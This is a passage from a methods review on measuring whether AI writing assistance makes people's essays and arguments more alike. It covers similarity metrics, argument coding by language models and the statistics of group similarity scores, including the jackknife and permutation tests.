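Comment length had misled one of the researchers before. Using DeBERTa, Liu had reported that conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT appeared, relative to their previous trend, while liberals' comments on another forum changed far less. But the conservatives' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking. Their similarity fell and levelled off with their length, which looked like a break in the trend.

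To test the effect of length, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed the original content. The random comments still produced 81% of the reported difference between the groups. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was not significant with any embedding model. Other researchers can run the replacement test with little computation because it needs no new embeddings.

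Length doesn't distort every model's scores. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined 4,410 texts and found no part of the embedding linked to length strongly enough to shift the cosine much. That fits the nearly flat result for mpnet, but other models may behave differently.

### Agreement with human readers

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) introduced a test that separates meaning from wording. People wrote five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible. They then chose one of their responses and rephrased it five times. For the prompt "So what did I miss in the first 20 minutes?", one rephrased set included "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". A measure of meaning should rate such a set as less varied than a set of five different answers.

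The table gives the share of sets that each measure sorted correctly with the best possible cutoff. Guessing would score 50%.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to online comments | Completions of a three-word opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of different n-grams | 77% | 67% | 68% |
| BERTScore | 77% | 74% | 69% |
| Cosine of sentence embeddings | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Other people's ratings | 95% | 81% | 89% |

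Sentence embeddings did clearly better than n-grams and came close to human raters on replies to comments. The test was designed to be hard for word-based measures, since the writers were told to vary their wording in both kinds of set. When Tevet and Berant varied a language model's temperature instead, n-gram measures followed the setting more closely than human ratings did. They took this as a sign that temperature mostly changes wording.

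Newer evidence on ordinary chatbot answers is less favourable to embeddings. Qiu and colleagues had people rate 90 pairs of answers separately for similarity of meaning and of form. The cosine of whole-answer embeddings correlated with the meaning ratings at 0.417, compared with 0.538 for BLEU and 0.525 for ROUGE-L. Matching sentence by sentence gave the highest correlation, 0.606. One pair with a cosine of 0.852 had average ratings of 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

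The two studies need not conflict. Tevet and Berant's writers avoided repeating themselves, but people and chatbots who make the same point often use some of the same words, which BLEU can detect. With only 90 pairs, the differences between these correlations are also uncertain. Sentence matching plausibly did better because two answers on one topic may resemble each other overall while few of their individual statements correspond.

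In *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), word-based scores, embeddings and a language model acting as judge largely agreed about which prompts drew unusual responses, but agreed much less about which of ten responses to the same prompt was the most unusual. Studies of homogenisation need this second kind of comparison. The n-gram scores also approached their maximum once the judge rated a set of responses as moderately varied, while embedding distance kept rising. If a class's essays already use different words, their content could therefore become more varied without changing the n-gram score.

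Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. Tevet and Berant found in pilot tests that people gave a varied set lower ratings if its responses were poor, and struggled to rate more than ten responses at a time. Partly for such reasons, *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) used a language model to rate variety. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that this is circular when the texts also come from language models, because model judges prefer writing like their own. It concludes that nobody has validated a measure of similarity in meaning at the scale of current claims about homogenisation, and proposes collecting human similarity ratings on matched sets of responses.

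### What each family detects and misses

Word-based and embedding measures can lead to different conclusions about the same writing. In one of Jo and Raghavan's experiments, people wrote short stories with or without a chatbot. The chatbot's first drafts shared a lot of wording. In the final versions, the two groups scored almost the same on word-based measures, but the AI-assisted stories still tended to be more alike on embedding measures. Length is unlikely to explain this, since every story had to be between 250 and 350 words. Jo and Raghavan infer that editing varied the phrasing more than the underlying narrative and style.

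The trend across language models also depends on the measure. Patel and colleagues found, using embeddings, that newer models from different companies gave more similar answers. Qiu and colleagues also found that whole-answer embeddings converged between 2024 and 2026. But of the 21 measures on which the distance between models changed significantly, 14 showed the models moving apart, including in wording and in the details of content. Patel and colleagues' earlier result may hold for broad themes, but it doesn't show that the answers have become more alike in every respect.

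| Family | What it can detect | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words and phrases: Jaccard, ROUGE-L, BLEU | Copying and light editing | Paraphrase; opposite claims in the same words |
| Repetition in joined texts: n-gram diversity, compression ratio | Stock phrases across a large collection | Paraphrase; which writers share a phrase; differences in length |
| Matched words: BERTScore | Synonyms and close rewording | Opposites; differences between sources whose scores bunch together |
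| Whole-text embeddings for meaning | Shared topics and many paraphrases | Whether writers make the same claim; layout; with some models, differences in length |
| Style embeddings | A similar manner of writing | The same idea in a different manner |

Fay and Gus can take opposite sides and their texts can still get a high score from any of these families. To find out whether they disagree, a researcher has to identify what each is claiming.

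## Comparing arguments and the structure of reasoning

A person can tell within a few seconds what Fay and Gus each claim. For thousands of essays, researchers usually have a language model list each essay's claims, mark which arguments from a prepared list appear in it, or rate the structure of its reasoning.

The extra work is worthwhile because writers can use a model's idea without using its wording, as Ben did. *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset recording how students used ChatGPT to write essays, includes 26 writers whose final texts contained no AI-generated words, although some may have used ChatGPT for ideas or information.

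### Key points and clusters

A *key point* is a one-sentence statement of an idea in an essay. Padmakumar and He had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo summarise each essay as a list of simple and distinct points, and got about seven per essay. They compared these lists as well as the full texts because overlap measures are less reliable on long documents, and because writers who polish an essay are more likely to change its phrasing than its points.

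Summarising can also remove what is distinctive about an essay. One writer argued that banning technology only stops children from telling their parents they use it. The model's list of key points includes "Limiting screen time may not be effective in the long run" but nothing about secrecy. Many essays on screen time could yield that key point, so extracting key points can make essays look more alike than they are.

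Padmakumar and He then used agglomerative clustering to decide which key points express the same idea. Each key point starts as its own cluster, and the software keeps merging the two closest clusters until the closest remaining pair is further apart than a chosen threshold. The distance between two key points is 1 − ROUGE-L. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their least similar members, which prevents a chain of small resemblances from joining unrelated ideas. The share of unique key points is the number of clusters divided by the number of key points.

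Three invented key points about Market Street show what the threshold does:

- "Closing the street would help shops."
- "Closing the street would hurt shops."
- "Local businesses would gain from more foot traffic."

The two opposite claims share five of their six words, so the distance between them is 1 − 10/12, or 0.17. The claim about local businesses shares only "would" with each of the others, so its distance from each is 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. At a threshold of 0.5, the software merges the opposites and counts the restatement as a new idea. At 0.9, it merges all three. No threshold makes the software correctly group "help shops" with "local businesses would gain" and keep "hurt shops" separate.

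On real essays, the threshold has a large effect on the score. These are the shares for the 100 essays that people wrote without a model:

| Distance threshold | Unique key points |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.2% |
| 0.6 | 94.1% |
| 0.7 | 79.2% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% |

At a threshold of 0.5, almost every key point counts as a new idea. At 0.8, two nine-word key points are close enough to merge if they share just two words, such as "the" and "should". A single percentage therefore means little, but a difference between groups is more convincing if it holds at every threshold. Padmakumar and He's main result, which concerns essays written with a tuned model, held at every threshold with both ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The order of their other two groups reversed at the loosest BERTScore threshold.

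Kim and colleagues used a model to judge overlap between arguments instead of clustering them by distance. The model labelled each pair as equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different, and the researchers counted the first two labels as a match. This method can tell "help" from "hurt", but it still has a cutoff, between strong and weak overlap.

Another option is to measure how isolated a claim is. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, had a model split essays into claims, reasons, evidence, counterarguments and rebuttals. They then gave each claim a rarity score:

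rarity = 1 − (average cosine similarity to the five nearest claims in the collection).

Claims in 1,375 school students' essays had an average rarity of 0.170, compared with 0.037 in 1,000 AI-generated essays on the same two topics. The score needs no threshold, but it has the weaknesses of any cosine similarity and depends on which other essays are in the collection. When the researchers ranked essays by how unusual their argument structure was, rankings based on 30 to 50 essays correlated at only about 0.5 with rankings based on the full set. Reaching a correlation of 0.8 took about 300 essays, far more than one class writes.

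### Checking essays against a fixed list

If researchers can list every relevant argument in advance, a grader only has to mark which ones appear in each essay. For example, if one essay contains arguments 2, 5 and 7 and another contains 2, 5 and 9, they share two of the four arguments used between them. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore 0.5, however differently the writers phrased the arguments.

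Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, used such a list in a preregistered experiment, meaning they recorded their main analyses in advance. Their 393 participants played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to address water contamination it had caused. In return, the city would drop its lawsuits and give up future claims. Participants received seven documents of varying relevance and trustworthiness, including a government brochure on the chemical, a campaign group's pamphlet and a birthday interview with the company's founder. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision.

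The experiment also varied when people could use a chatbot that had all seven documents. Some had it for the first third of the time, some for the last third, some throughout and some not at all.

A complete list is possible because the set of documents is closed. A list for Market Street might include shops, clean air and parking but omit Ella's journey home from night shifts, and the grader would then have nothing to mark in the most unusual reply.

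#### How well the graders agreed

A language model did the grading, and one of the researchers checked it by scoring 100 participants' essays by hand. The two agreed 94.7% of the time on whether an essay contained a given argument. That figure flatters the grader, because most arguments are missing from most essays. If two graders each marked an argument as present in a random 10% of essays, they would still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

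κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Zhi and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.76. In Kim and colleagues' study, two human annotators reached 0.80 on whether two arguments substantially overlapped, and 0.61 when choosing among the four labels. The model's grading against the list therefore agreed with a person's about as closely as two people's judgements of overlap agreed with each other, although the tasks differ.

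#### What the experiment found

Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements of whether sources were trustworthy, and lost points for errors and repetition. With 10 minutes, people with early access had the highest average, 3.80, and people with late access the lowest, 1.86. With 30 minutes, the pattern reversed, and people with late access or none averaged about 5.8, compared with 4.7 for continuous access and 4.5 for early access. The reversal was statistically significant overall, but none of the differences between pairs of groups at 30 minutes was significant.

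Zhi and colleagues then looked for an explanation by grading the chatbot's answers against the same list. This let them separate the arguments the chatbot had given a participant from those it had not. They had not preregistered this analysis.

| Chatbot access | Arguments per essay, 10 minutes | Arguments per essay, 30 minutes | Arguments in the chatbot's answers, 30 minutes | Extra arguments not from the chatbot, 30 minutes compared with 10 |
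|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3.72 | 4.56 | 4.16 | 0.28 |
| Continuous | 3.26 | 4.42 | 6.73 | 0.07 |
| Late | 2.58 | 5.25 | 3.65 | 1.80 |
| None | 3.03 | 5.12 | none | 2.10 |

When they had more time, people who had the chatbot from the start added almost no arguments beyond the chatbot's, while those who began alone added about two. Zhi and colleagues suggest that early access limited people's later deliberation. Few participants pasted the chatbot's text into their essays (no more than 15% in any group), so a search for copied passages would have missed most of the overlap with the chatbot's arguments.

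However, the comparison favours people who saw less of the chatbot. Someone without access has no chatbot answers to overlap with, so every argument they add counts as their own. People with continuous access saw 3.52 of the listed arguments in 10 minutes and 6.73 in 30, so an argument they had thought of themselves was more likely to match one of the chatbot's as time went on. Comparing the unaided essays with answers that other participants received would show how much overlap to expect by coincidence. The analysis also measures similarity only to the chatbot's suggestions, so it can't show whether an argument the chatbot never gave a participant also appears in many other people's essays.

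Saved drafts are stronger evidence because they show which arguments people added after the chatbot became available, which makes a coincidental match with its answers much less likely. For people with late access, the researchers had a copy of each essay from just before that point. In the 30-minute group, eight of the 48 had argued only against the offer. They later added an average of 2.22 arguments in favour, which also appeared in the chatbot's answers. One of them asked whether the city should accept, received a list of pros and cons, and added a passage about financial relief.

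### Scoring how an essay reasons

Essays can follow the same plan while arguing for different positions. In the *New York Times* debates, Kim and colleagues labelled the role of every paragraph and found that models followed a supporting paragraph with a proposal 29.4% of the time, compared with 12.3% for people.

Other researchers use rating scales. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 1,375 student essays as the rarity study, on car-free cities and the US Electoral College. GPT-5-mini rewrote each essay three times, under different instructions. The first simply asked it to improve the essay. The second asked for a stronger argument structure, counterarguments with rebuttals, and better links between paragraphs. The third told it to rewrite the essay in its own way. The model also wrote 1,375 essays from scratch, bringing the total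 to 6,875.

GPT-5 then rated every essay from 1 to 5 on five features:

- *Cohesion*: how well sentences and paragraphs connect.
- *Structural originality*: how far the essay departs from standard templates.
- *Argument depth*: how many steps of inference link claims to evidence.
- *Perspective plurality*: how many viewpoints the essay includes and how well it integrates them.
- *Abstract–concrete oscillation*: how often and how purposefully it moves between general claims and examples.

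The measure of convergence is the relative change in variance (the square of the standard deviation) from the original essays to the rewritten ones. The standard deviation of cohesion fell from 0.47 to 0.22 under the "improve" instruction, so the variance fell by 78% (0.22²/0.47² − 1 ≈ −0.78).

| Change in variance | "Improve" | Strengthen the structure | Rewrite freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | −78% | −68% | −69% |
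| Structural originality | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Argument depth | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Perspective plurality | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Abstract–concrete oscillation | +36% | +41% | +31% |

Cohesion converged the most under every instruction (70% to 78%, according to the paper's abstract). Under "improve", the least cohesive third of essays rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07, while the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12. A teacher might welcome this, since most of the convergence came from weak essays getting better. On both topics, argument depth became more uniform after a vague prompt and more varied after a specific one.

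Average perspective plurality rose under all three instructions, from 1.62 to between 1.97 and 3.43, and its variance increased clearly under two of them. This does not show that the group's views became more diverse, because the rating describes the viewpoints within one essay, not whether other essays contain the same ones. If the model added the same objection about bus services to every essay on car-free cities, plurality would rise while the essays' content converged. The increase in variance came mainly from the Electoral College essays, and variance changed little on the other topic.

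Despite the paper's title, no student took part in the rewriting. GPT-5-mini revised existing essays in a single pass, and nobody chose which changes to accept. This is equivalent to setting a, the chance that a writer keeps a suggestion, to 1 in the earlier formula C × a². Inoshita and colleagues acknowledge that real students might reject changes and so keep more variety, or might drift further towards the model's usual patterns over several rounds. Their results show how GPT-5-mini changes student essays when every revision is kept, but don't measure how much students would rely on it.

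### When a language model does the coding

All these methods are circular in the same way as having language models rate the variety of machine-written text, because the judging model's own tendencies may produce the result.

In the rewriting study, GPT-5 rated text by a smaller model from the same company. Inoshita and colleagues had GPT-5 rate every essay three times and found that the ratings barely changed. The ratings are therefore repeatable, but they could be consistently wrong, and the study had no human ratings to compare them with. The researchers argue that studying variance instead of average scores reduces the effect of any favouritism. But favouritism can also reduce variance. If GPT-5 gives nearly every fluent, machine-written essay about 4 for cohesion, the scores will converge even if human readers would see large differences.

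There is good evidence that automatic judges respond to more than the argument itself. Kim and colleagues gave six judges pairs of essays that made the same main argument, one written by a person and the other by a model. Five judges preferred the model's essay in 89% to 100% of debates. Preferring an essay is different from misreading its claims, but a judge this sensitive to the writing may also match arguments more readily when a model has phrased them.

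Suppose 20% of essay pairs share an argument, both among people who used a model and among people who didn't. If the judge detects 95% of the matches in the tidier, model-assisted essays but only 75% in the others, the measured rates will be 19% for assisted pairs and 15% for unaided pairs. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the people who used a model made more similar arguments.

Models and people may also extract different content from the same material. In *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis* (2026), a study of health services research, human coders emphasised relationships between people, while the model focused more on structures and processes, and it under-reported problems. A model with that tendency could remove the same kinds of detail from every essay in a collection.

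The reliability of a coding model depends on the task. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) reports kappas of only 0.33 to 0.44 between three models and human coders on categories that need interpretation, such as whether a comment shares negative feedback. Checking a text for arguments on a list is easier, which probably explains much of the higher agreement in the water-contamination experiment.

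The results also depend on which model codes the essays. Inoshita and colleagues repeated their rarity analysis using models from three companies to do the coding. The average correlation between models' rarity scores was 0.62 for evidence, 0.48 for claims and 0.23 for argument structure, so an essay with an unusual structure according to one model could easily be ordinary according to another. Such differences can affect a study's conclusions. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) cites evaluations in which unstable coding changed the statistical results, and *Toward Responsible and Epistemically Grounded Multilingual LLMs for Computational Social Science* (2026) describes work showing that ignoring coding errors can bias estimates and make p-values inaccurate.

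The most direct safeguard is for people to code a sample from every group without knowing which essays had a model's help, and to report agreement for each group separately. An overall figure could hide the gap in the made-up example. Zhi and colleagues reported slightly higher agreement for the chatbot's answers (95.5%, kappa 0.81) than for people's essays (94.7%, kappa 0.76). The difference is small, but in the direction that would cause trouble. Using a second company's model as a check is cheaper, though models from different companies may have the same blind spots.

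### Shared arguments and shared thinking

Even perfect coding would only establish that two essays contain the same argument. Zhi and colleagues note that participants may have reached the chatbot's arguments independently, which is plausible because everyone had the same seven documents. Among participants with late access and 30 minutes, the most common approach, described by 31%, was to use the chatbot for reassurance about arguments they had already formed. Their essays could match the chatbot's answers even though their own reasoning came first.

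People who write similar essays may also have learned different amounts. After the 30-minute task, participants without the chatbot correctly summarised an average of 2.99 of the seven documents from memory, compared with 2.03 for those with continuous access. One person from each group could still receive identical marks if their essays were scored against a list of arguments. In the Market Street example, Ana and Ben would receive the same mark for the point about shops, although Ben checked it and Ana pasted it in.

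Different arguments can likewise come from shared thinking. Suppose two council members ask the chatbot what the decision is about, and it describes a choice between money now and health later. One votes for the money and the other for health. The grader finds no argument in common, but neither member has asked whether the city could refuse the offer and still make the company pay.

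## From pairs of texts to a score for a group

A claim that writers have grown more alike is about a group, but most similarity measures compare two texts at a time. The usual way to get from one to the other is to average. Padmakumar and He give each essay a homogenisation score, which is its mean similarity to all the other essays in its group on the same topic. For an essay d in a set of n essays, it is

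hom(d) = Σ sim(d, d′) / (n − 1),

where the sum runs over the other essays d′. The group's score is the average of its essays' scores. When every essay is on the same topic, this equals the average similarity over all pairs.

Suppose a measure gives these invented similarities for four of the Market Street replies:

| | Ana | Ben | Dev | Ella | Score of this reply | Group score without this reply |
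|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.733 | 0.667 |
| Ben | 0.82 | – | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.747 | 0.653 |
| Dev | 0.78 | 0.80 | – | 0.58 | 0.720 | 0.680 |
| Ella | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | – | 0.600 | 0.800 |

Ana's score is (0.82 + 0.78 + 0.60) / 3, or 0.733. The four scores average 0.70, and so do the six pairs. Leaving out the reply from Ella, who wrote about getting home from night shifts, would raise the group's score from 0.70 to 0.80.

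### Scores that do not average over pairs

Pooled measures, such as the share of n-grams that are distinct, score a group's essays as one collection. For the essays that Padmakumar and He's participants wrote alone, this share was 0.119 for single words and 0.991 for five-word runs, so the score depends largely on the length of the run.

A pooled score also depends on the size of the collection. If ten writers submitted the same essay, and no n-gram occurred twice within it, the share of different n-grams would be 0.10. With twenty writers it would be 0.05, although mean pairwise similarity would be 1 in both cases. Pooled scores are therefore comparable only between groups with similar numbers of essays of similar length.

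The pairwise average and the pooled share also give different weight to a phrase that many writers use. When k writers use the same phrase, they add k − 1 repetitions to the collection but form k(k − 1)/2 pairs that share it. One phrase used by ten people adds nine repetitions and 45 matching pairs, while nine phrases each shared by two people add nine repetitions but only nine matching pairs. If a model gave everybody the same sentence, the pairwise average would respond more strongly than the pooled share.

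Variance is a third option, though for embeddings it is often the pairwise average in another form. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let Q be the average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean. Then

mean cosine between different texts = 1 − Q × n / (n − 1).

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* uses this conversion for sets of 50 responses. If the numbers in the table are cosines, Q is 0.225. Su and colleagues make a similar point about average cosine distance, which is a linear function of average cosine similarity. If a study finds convergence on all three measures, that counts as one finding rather than three.

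To measure the variance of a single feature, researchers give each text a score that doesn't depend on the other texts. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, score the complexity of each text's writing and track the variance of that score from month to month. Inoshita and colleagues compared the variance of structure ratings and used a bootstrap to estimate a range for each change. They drew essays at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculated the result 10,000 times. The 78% fall in the variance of cohesion under the "improve" instruction had a 95% interval of about 74% to 82%. However, the result applies only to the chosen feature, and two essays with the same cohesion rating may have no argument in common.

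A group's average can also shift without its texts becoming more alike, and neither variance nor mean similarity would show this. Inoshita and colleagues therefore compare the groups' centres, defined by each group's average on the five structural ratings. They divide the distance between the rewritten and original essays by the sum of that distance and the distance between the rewritten essays and those the model wrote from scratch. A value above 0.5 means that the rewritten essays are closer to the model's essays than to the originals. The three rewriting instructions gave values from 0.70 to 0.76.

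### How uncertain is a group score?

An ordinary t-test checks whether the difference between two groups' scores could be due to which people happened to take part. It compares the difference with its standard error, the typical amount by which the difference would vary from sample to sample. The test assumes that the observations are independent, but homogenisation scores are not. Ella's reply gives her a low score and also lowers the scores of Ana, Ben and Dev, so replacing her with another participant would change all four scores.

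Treating each pair as an observation makes the problem worse. A group of 100 essays has 4,950 pairs but at most 100 essays' worth of independent information. Political scientists have the same difficulty with pairs of countries, because a change of leadership in one country can affect its relations with all the others. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, simulated samples of 20 to 150 members, or 190 to 11,175 pairs. Standard errors that ignored shared members were far too small at every sample size. Their correction, which allows any two pairs with a member in common to be related, became reliable once samples reached about 50 to 100 members. It also works in a regression, so a researcher could use it while adjusting for the difference in length between the two texts in each pair.

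#### The jackknife

Jo and Raghavan treat the group score as a second-order U-statistic, which is an average of some function over every possible pair in a sample. They estimate its uncertainty with a jackknife. This leaves out one writer at a time, recalculates the group score from the remaining pairs, and measures how much the results vary:

standard error = √[ ((n − 1)/n) × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² ],

where Sᵢ is the group score without writer i and S̄ is the average of those scores. The last column of the table holds the four values of Sᵢ, and they give a standard error of 0.101. The usual formula, applied to the four replies' own scores, gives 0.034.

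The jackknife standard error is exactly three times as large. In general, when each writer contributes one text, the ratio is 2(n − 1)/(n − 2), which is 2.25 for ten writers and 2.02 for a hundred. It stays close to 2 in large groups because each text affects the average twice, once through its own score and once through everyone else's. Recruiting more people reduces both standard errors, but the jackknife's remains more than twice as large.

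This can change a study's conclusions. In large groups, a difference with a p-value of 0.01 by the ordinary test has a p-value of about 0.20 after the correction. Padmakumar and He used ordinary t-tests on homogenisation scores, including a separate test for each topic with ten essays per group. For full essays about stereotypical characters, the comparison between people who wrote alone and people who used the tuned model gave p = 0.02. With standard errors 2.25 times as large, the p-value would be about 0.3. Their overall finding draws on ten topics, so it doesn't depend on any one of these tests, but the number of topics with a significant difference is probably too high.

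The researcher should leave out one writer at a time rather than one essay. Padmakumar and He collected 300 essays from 38 people, who each wrote between three and nine. A writer may use a favourite phrase in several essays, so leaving out one essay at a time would still understate the uncertainty.

*On the Theoretical Properties of the Network Jackknife* (2020) cites a proof by Efron and Stein that, for independent observations, the jackknife tends to overestimate the variance, so its errors are on the cautious side. But the jackknife doesn't work for medians, even in large samples, so a researcher who compares groups by their median homogenisation score needs another method.

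#### Permutation tests

A permutation test doesn't need a formula for the standard error. If the model made no difference to anyone's text, the labels "with model" and "without model" are arbitrary. The researcher shuffles the labels, recalculates both group scores and records the difference, then repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. Each shuffle relabels whole texts and recalculates the scores, so the test accounts for each text affecting many pairs. With four essays in each group, there are only 70 ways to assign the labels, so even the most extreme result would have a two-sided p-value of 2/70, or about 0.03.

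A permutation test suits pooled scores because each collection has only one score, and a t-test needs several per group to average. To compare two groups' shares of unique key points, Padmakumar and He pooled the groups' essays and split them at random 1,000 times, although the same people had written in both groups. Swapping labels only between essays from the same writer's session would follow the experiment's design more closely.

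A significant permutation test shows that the groups differ, but not necessarily in how similar their texts are. *Randomization Inference* (2024) explains that permutation tests of U-statistics are exact when both groups come from the same distribution, but can mislead about the quantity being compared when the distributions differ. For example, a model might change which subjects people write about without making their texts more similar to one another. The remedy is to divide the difference in similarity by a suitable standard error, in the real data and in every shuffle. Aronow and colleagues point out that a permutation test also doesn't supply a valid confidence interval. Reporting a range for the increase in similarity still requires something like the jackknife.

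### From a group score to a share of writers

If the difference is real and the model caused it, one might try to infer the extent of reliance from the size of the rise. A simple formula illustrates what that would involve, but it is not an established method of estimation.

Assume that a share p of a large group relies on the model and the rest write independently. Two writers chosen at random both rely on it with probability p², and neither does with probability (1 − p)². Let a be the mean similarity of two reliant writers' texts, m that of a mixed pair, and h that of two independent writers' texts. Then

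mean similarity = p²a + 2p(1 − p)m + (1 − p)²h.

Ecologists use the same calculation as one measure of diversity. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) describes Rao's quadratic entropy, the average dissimilarity of two individuals drawn at random from a population.

The table sets a at 0.80 and h at 0.70, and gives the result for two values of m.

| Share who rely, p | Pairs in which both rely | Mean similarity if m = 0.70 | Mean similarity if m = 0.65 |
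|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 0.709 | 0.688 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 0.736 | 0.712 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.800 | 0.800 |

When m equals h, only pairs in which both writers rely on a model raise the score, so the rise is proportional to p². Mean similarity rises by 0.009 when 30% of the group relies on a model and by 0.036, four times as much, when 60% does.

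Inferring the share of writers who rely on the model from h is therefore risky. Suppose nobody relies on the model, but independent writers' texts become slightly more alike, and h rises from 0.70 to 0.71. A researcher still assuming a baseline of 0.70 would solve 0.10p² = 0.01 and conclude that about 32% of the group relied on the model. Even an error of 0.001 in the baseline would produce an estimate of 10%. With some embedding models, differences in text length alone can shift cosine similarity by far more than that.

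The estimated share of writers who rely on the model also depends on a, which researchers seldom know. A score of 0.709 implies a share of 42% if a is 0.75, 30% if it is 0.80, and 21% if it is 0.90.

In the last column, m is lower than h, which may happen if reliant writers' texts differ from everyone else's. The group's score then falls at first as reliance spreads, and a group in which half the writers rely on the model scores the same as one in which nobody does. A lower m is plausible, because in Jo and Raghavan's experiments the chatbot's drafts formed a cluster apart from the stories people wrote unaided, although editing brought the final versions closer to those stories.

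Dividing writers into two types is a simplification that fits some tasks better than others. Jo and Raghavan found that most people with access to the chatbot kept either much of its text or very little. But in Padmakumar and He's experiment, the model wrote between 20% and 50% of the characters in most of the essays written with its help, so a single share of "reliant writers" would describe those essays poorly.

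Jo and Raghavan offer a ratio that removes the measure's arbitrary scale. They calculate how much more similar the final assisted texts are to each other than unaided texts are, then divide this by the same difference for the chatbot's first drafts. A ratio of 1 means that the final texts kept all of the drafts' extra similarity, and 0 means that they kept none. The ratio isn't the share of people who relied on the chatbot. If 30% of writers submitted their drafts unchanged and the rest wrote independently, the ratio would be 0.09, assuming that a chatbot draft is as similar to an independent text as two independent texts are to each other.

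### Who relied on the model?

Even a correct estimate of p would not show which writers relied on the model. In the table of four replies, Ben has the highest score, although Ana relied on the model more. Dev, who never opened the model, scores only 0.013 less than Ana. An essay's score also depends on who else is in the group. If several other night-shift workers had written to the city, Ella's score would have risen without any change to her text.

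Suppose 30 students in a class of 100 relied on a model, with a = 0.80 and m = h = 0.70. A reliant student's expected score is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.73, and an independent student's is 0.70. If individual scores follow a bell curve around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.04, a teacher who questions everyone scoring above 0.73 will question about 15 of the 30 reliant students and about 16 of the 70 independent ones.

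## Comparing a text with the suggestions its writer saw

A copy of what the model wrote for Ana would allow a more direct test of her reliance than comparing her text with other people's. Researchers who run their own experiments usually have such a copy, and some writing software also logs every keystroke. The main measures need different records:

| Measure | Record needed | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
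| Similarity to the suggestion | The suggestion and the finished text | Shared words, meaning or tone |
| N-gram adoption score | The whole conversation with the model and the finished text | Runs of words that the model supplied |
| Acceptance and modification rates | A log of every suggestion and the writer's response | Decisions to take or change a suggestion |
| Keystroke measures | A log of every insertion and deletion | Text typed by the writer and text inserted from the model |
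| AI-text detection | The finished text alone | Signs of machine writing or editing |

### Scoring texts against a suggestion

Welzel and Vincent used the first of these measures in an experiment with 47 people, after excluding seven others who seemed to have used an outside model. Everyone read "After Twenty Years", a short story by O. Henry about two old friends, Bob and Jimmy. Bob turns out to be a wanted man, and Jimmy a policeman. Each person then did two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without:

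- The analytical task was to judge Bob's decision to wait for his friend, using two details from the story. The suggestion was a complete one-paragraph answer.
- The creative task was to rewrite the final scene from Jimmy's point of view. The suggestion was a five-point outline with a note on what to focus on.

Any two texts about this story will share names and events, so Welzel and Vincent set a baseline by scoring the unassisted texts, whose writers never saw the suggestions, against the same suggestions. If assisted texts score higher, the difference is evidence that the suggestions influenced the writing.

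Welzel and Vincent used four measures. The first two were Jaccard similarity and the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. The third was a cosine similarity based on each word's dictionary form and part of speech. They call this structural alignment, although it ignores word order and so depends heavily on shared vocabulary. The fourth compared whether the two texts' sentences were positive, negative or neutral.

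| Measure | Without a suggestion | With a suggestion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Words with part of speech | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Match in sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

All four scores rose, but the rise in embedding similarity was not statistically significant. The evidence for the first two is also fairly weak, because only sentiment has a p-value below 0.0125, the threshold under a common correction for running four tests. Welzel and Vincent describe their tests as exploratory and did not choose a main measure in advance.

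#### A direct answer or an outline

Most of the increase came from the analytical task. Asterisks mark the significant differences.

| Measure | Analytical, no suggestion | Analytical, direct answer | Creative, no suggestion | Creative, outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 0.104 | 0.128* | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Words with part of speech | 0.035 | 0.061* | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.670 | 0.707 | 0.615 | 0.643 |
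| Match in sentiment | 0.070 | 0.147* | 0.011 | 0.036* |

People adopted more from a finished answer than from an outline, but the difference could come from the form of help, the kind of writing or both, as Welzel and Vincent acknowledge. Nobody received an outline for the analytical task or a finished scene for the creative one. Separating the two effects would take an experiment with both forms of help on both tasks.

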